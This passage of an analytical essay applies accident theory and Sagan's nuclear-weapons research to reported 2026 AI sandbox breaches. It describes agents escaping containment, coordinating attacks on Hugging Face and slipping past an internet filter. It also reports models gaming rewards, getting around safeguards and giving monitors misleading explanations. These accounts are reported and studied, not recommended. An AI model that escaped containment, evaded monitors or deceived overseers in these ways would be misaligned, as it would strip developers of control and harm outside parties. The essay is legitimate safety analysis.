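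Adding safeguards may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact with the others. Perrow also argued that in such systems, complexity calls for people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict central control, and he doubted that one organisation could provide both.

Under Perrow's theory, a containment failure should involve several faults and leave little time to react, and a safeguard may well be one of the causes. NORAD's false alarms of June 1980 fit the theory in one respect, because a safeguard contributed to them. A faulty component made the messages that tested the communication lines indicate an attack. However, officers had time to check with the sensor sites, so the system was less tightly coupled than the theory requires.

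Anthropic's hacking exercises also combined several faults, including the open connection and the false statement in the prompt. It would have been hard to foresee how these faults would interact, but a basic check would have revealed the connection, and months passed before Anthropic looked. Perrow's theory helps to explain why the faults did so much damage together, but not why nobody made the check.

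Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's prediction. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled, yet serious accidents were rare. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks, and leaders who put safety ahead of short-term output. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor on deck has the authority and duty to stop flight operations if they see a danger. This is also an answer to Perrow's dilemma, because the organisation follows strict central rules most of the time but gives authority to whoever is closest to the problem when something goes wrong.

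This research predicts that containment will hold best where people expect it to fail and can easily stop the work. The Xerox worm supports the prediction, because its designers distrusted their cap and built an emergency stop. OpenAI's decision of 27 June supports it as a contrasting case, because staff had found the problem but advised that the run could continue.

However, the researchers studied only organisations with good records, so they could not tell how many organisations with bad records had the same habits. Carriers also refine their procedures over decades with aircraft that change slowly. An AI company may have only a few months' experience with a model before a more capable one replaces it.

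### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear forces. He chose a case that should have favoured the Berkeley researchers. The military had money, discipline and an overwhelming reason to prevent an accidental nuclear war, and no such war had happened. Many dangerous near misses even under these conditions would be strong evidence for Perrow.

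Sagan found a troubling number of close calls with nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also sounded at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm rang, and pilots prepared to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove towards the runway and signalled them to stop.

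A few days later, radar operators reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Someone had been running a test tape simulating such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. Seventeen years later, test data also caused NORAD's 1979 alarm.

In another case, a safeguard created a new danger. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, partly so that the crew could report whether the base still existed if communications with it failed. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. If there had been one, commanders might have lost both the radar and the bomber and mistaken this for a Soviet attack.

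Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. He also found that the military learned less from near misses than the Berkeley research would suggest, because people had reasons to hide their mistakes or present near misses as proof that the system worked.

La Porte replied that Sagan had made the Berkeley research sound more optimistic than it was. Near misses are also ambiguous evidence, since the officer who stopped the interceptors could be an example of luck or of a backup that worked. The Duluth alarm and the Thule bomber are harder to dismiss, because in those cases the precautions produced the danger. Sagan's study shows that strongly wanting to avoid disaster and having avoided it so far are not enough to establish that safeguards work, though it doesn't give a probability of accidental nuclear war.

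### The costs of stopping

An organisation can also judge the risk correctly and go ahead because most of the harm would fall on others. Suppose a fault in a training run has a 2% chance of causing a breach. The breach would cost the company $5 million and outsiders $50 million, and fixing the fault first would cost the company $500,000 in delays. The company's expected loss from going ahead is $100,000, so the fix would cost it more than it saves. The expected loss to everyone, including outsiders, is $1.1 million, which makes the fix worthwhile overall.

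Competition gives developers more to lose from delays. In September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes a related belief in the industry, that no rival would act as responsibly, so the safest course is to get there first. This could hardly be true of more than one company at once, and any company that holds this belief has a reason not to examine it closely.

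Competition can also produce overconfidence when companies' risk estimates are right on average, because the companies that go ahead tend to be the ones that underestimated the risk. Suppose five companies assess the same sandbox, which has a true escape risk of 5%, and estimate the risk at 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. If each goes ahead only when its own estimate is below 4%, two of them do, and their average estimate is 2%.

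Isolation is also expensive because connections are useful. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says that agents' ability to use tools, query outside services and work with other agents opens up significant economic opportunities. OpenAI's sandbox had a limited connection so that models could install software. Gold (2026) reports in *What went wrong* that Jessica Ji, of the research centre CSET, told CNN that stricter testing might mean flying engineers to a data centre to plug into its network. That would be reasonable for a few dangerous tests, but very expensive for tens of thousands of agents.

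Outside evaluators also have an incentive to please the companies they evaluate, because those companies give them access voluntarily. One expert quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that as a result "you have to stay on their good side". Evaluators may therefore be reluctant to embarrass a company by reporting weak containment, even though they are the people best placed to report it.

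If incentives are the main explanation, safeguards should be weakest where they are most burdensome. That fits OpenAI, whose executives reportedly told worried employees that tests had to go ahead quickly so that models could be released on time. But incentives don't explain the open connection in Anthropic's exercises well, because the exercises were supposed to run without internet access anyway and closing the connection would have been almost no burden.

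### Whether the laboratories skipped the basics

Many security specialists gave a simpler explanation of the 2026 breaches. CSO Online, a trade publication, interviewed about half a dozen of them in October. *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI, summarises their view that the laboratories had neglected containment practices that were standard by the 1990s. The quotations below are second-hand, from that summary.

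Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said that OpenAI's agents got out through a hole that was "not configured correctly on the containment side". Dan Wallach of RAND pointed out that the break-in at Hugging Face "went on for days, and nobody noticed". Gary McGraw, co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, said of the leading laboratories, "They are not as good as they think they are, honestly." OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CSO Online's requests for comment.

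McGraw accused the laboratories of overconfidence. The specialists thought this arose because the laboratories treated cybersecurity as a branch of AI safety, in which they considered themselves the leading experts, and so rejected advice from people who had built sandboxes for decades. This explanation is plausible, although security specialists have a professional interest in telling companies to listen to them.

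The specialists' diagnosis fits Anthropic's open connection very well. Lee's description of OpenAI's case is less accurate if OpenAI is right that the agents used previously unknown flaws, since nobody can configure a system to prevent a flaw they don't know about. Wallach's point holds either way, because OpenAI could have watched the runs more closely. Wallach also gave the counter-example of the French company Mistral, which noticed a model trying to operate beyond its test environment and cut it off.

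Some specialists had learned about the problem from their own agents. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that an agent at Armadin, a security start-up, tried to break out of its virtual machine during a basic hacking exercise because it thought the answer might be on the computer outside. Evan Peña, a co-founder, said, "We had to learn how to add the guardrails". Such experience made the behaviour easier to foresee, but it also suggests that textbook precautions needed some adapting.

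### Whether capabilities outran the threat models

A threat model is a list of what a defender expects an attacker to be able to do. OpenAI has said that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, which implies that the models had become more dangerous than its threat model allowed for. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its main safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

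Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, thought that OpenAI's assessment went out of date even within a single test. In his view, the company relied on a judgement of the model's intent made at the start, when it should have reassessed the risk each time the model gained new abilities (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*).

An outdated threat model is an excuse only if the growth in AI models' abilities was hard to predict. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, says the latest models' abilities reflect long-term trends rather than a sudden jump. It cites researchers who predicted in early 2025 that scores on a software-engineering benchmark would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year, and calls their forecast largely accurate. A company can use such trends to plan for the abilities of next year's model.

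However, a trend in scores that forecasts 87% on a programming test doesn't suggest that isolated agents will set up a secret message board. The developers' explanation is therefore reasonable for the scale and organisation of the attack on Hugging Face, but it doesn't explain well how an agent could get out at all.

In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, Harvard computer scientist James Mickens says his group published a paper in 2025 on making sandbox escapes harder. He recalls some people telling him that he was guarding against "a sci-fi eventuality". He doesn't say who they were, so his account is evidence that some people dismissed the danger, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic did.

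### Whether better security is enough

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, METR's Ajeya Cotra calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments. She argues that developers can strengthen a sandbox, but in six months their agents will be much more capable, and agents with the same motives will search just as hard for holes. Cotra wants developers to stop models from being motivated to cheat, and common rules so that companies can't gain by ignoring the problem.

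Cotra's argument depends on the motives staying the same, and there is evidence that they can change. One of Anthropic's models reliably gave up an impossible exercise once the company told it that it could stop without penalty. But it is much easier to check whether a network connection is closed than whether a model will behave well in a new setting. A company that relied on good behaviour instead of isolation could become overconfident in that behaviour.

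*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what models can do. Schneier on Security calls attempts at control futile and says that policy should turn to defence. That seems too strong. Potential victims do need better defences, but closing Anthropic's open connection would have prevented real break-ins with little effort.

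These explanations imply different outcomes after a laboratory improves its security. If the main problem was neglect of basic security, escapes should become rare once it is in place, but if Cotra is right, they should continue as agents improve. In September 2026 an agent at OpenAI got past an internet filter, weeks after the company promised stronger isolation. This slightly supports Cotra's explanation, but the new controls may not have been in place everywhere, and a leaky filter is also a basic security fault.

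### Doubts inside the laboratories

These explanations assume that the developers were confident. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. Many employees no longer believed that the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026).

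Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. They worried that reinforcement learning teaches models to game their rewards and get around safeguards, and that the most advanced models sometimes give monitors misleading explanations. NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* quotes one researcher as saying that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

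In reply, Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow or withhold releases even when this was costly. To strengthen security, it had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. As reported, neither company promised that containment would hold, so their replies differ greatly from AECL's assurances to hospitals.

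People who doubt that they can control a system but keep building it are knowingly taking a risk. Anthropic did something like this in August, when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It was still using its most capable models "heavily" for its own work, including one it did not plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). OpenAI also chose to test models without their usual safeguards, which it said were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face breach (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026).

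Containment may be trusted too far because the people who doubt it are not the ones making the decisions. Some of the employees in the November report feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, which suggests they did not expect executives to share their doubts and act on them. By contrast, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, says in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers express fear privately but try to sound sensible in the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger.

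However, Coxon and Hubinger were talking about whether AI could kill everyone, and someone can fear that while completely trusting the sandbox currently in use. The November doubts also came after the summer's breaches, so they don't show what anyone believed when OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July. Two employees' warnings to OpenAI's executives about monitoring, made months before the breach, are better evidence of that. Even two dozen sources are a small and probably unrepresentative group at companies that employ thousands of people.

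People can knowingly accept a risk and still underestimate it. An executive who accepts what she believes is a 1% chance of a breach, when the evidence points to 10%, has done both. Calling the risk "low" doesn't show whether someone underestimated it, because there is no number to compare with the evidence. Overconfidence and knowingly accepted risk both remain possible explanations for the restart in July. Knowingly accepted risk better explains the decision to keep training and using models in November, at least for those who had heard their colleagues' doubts and shared them.
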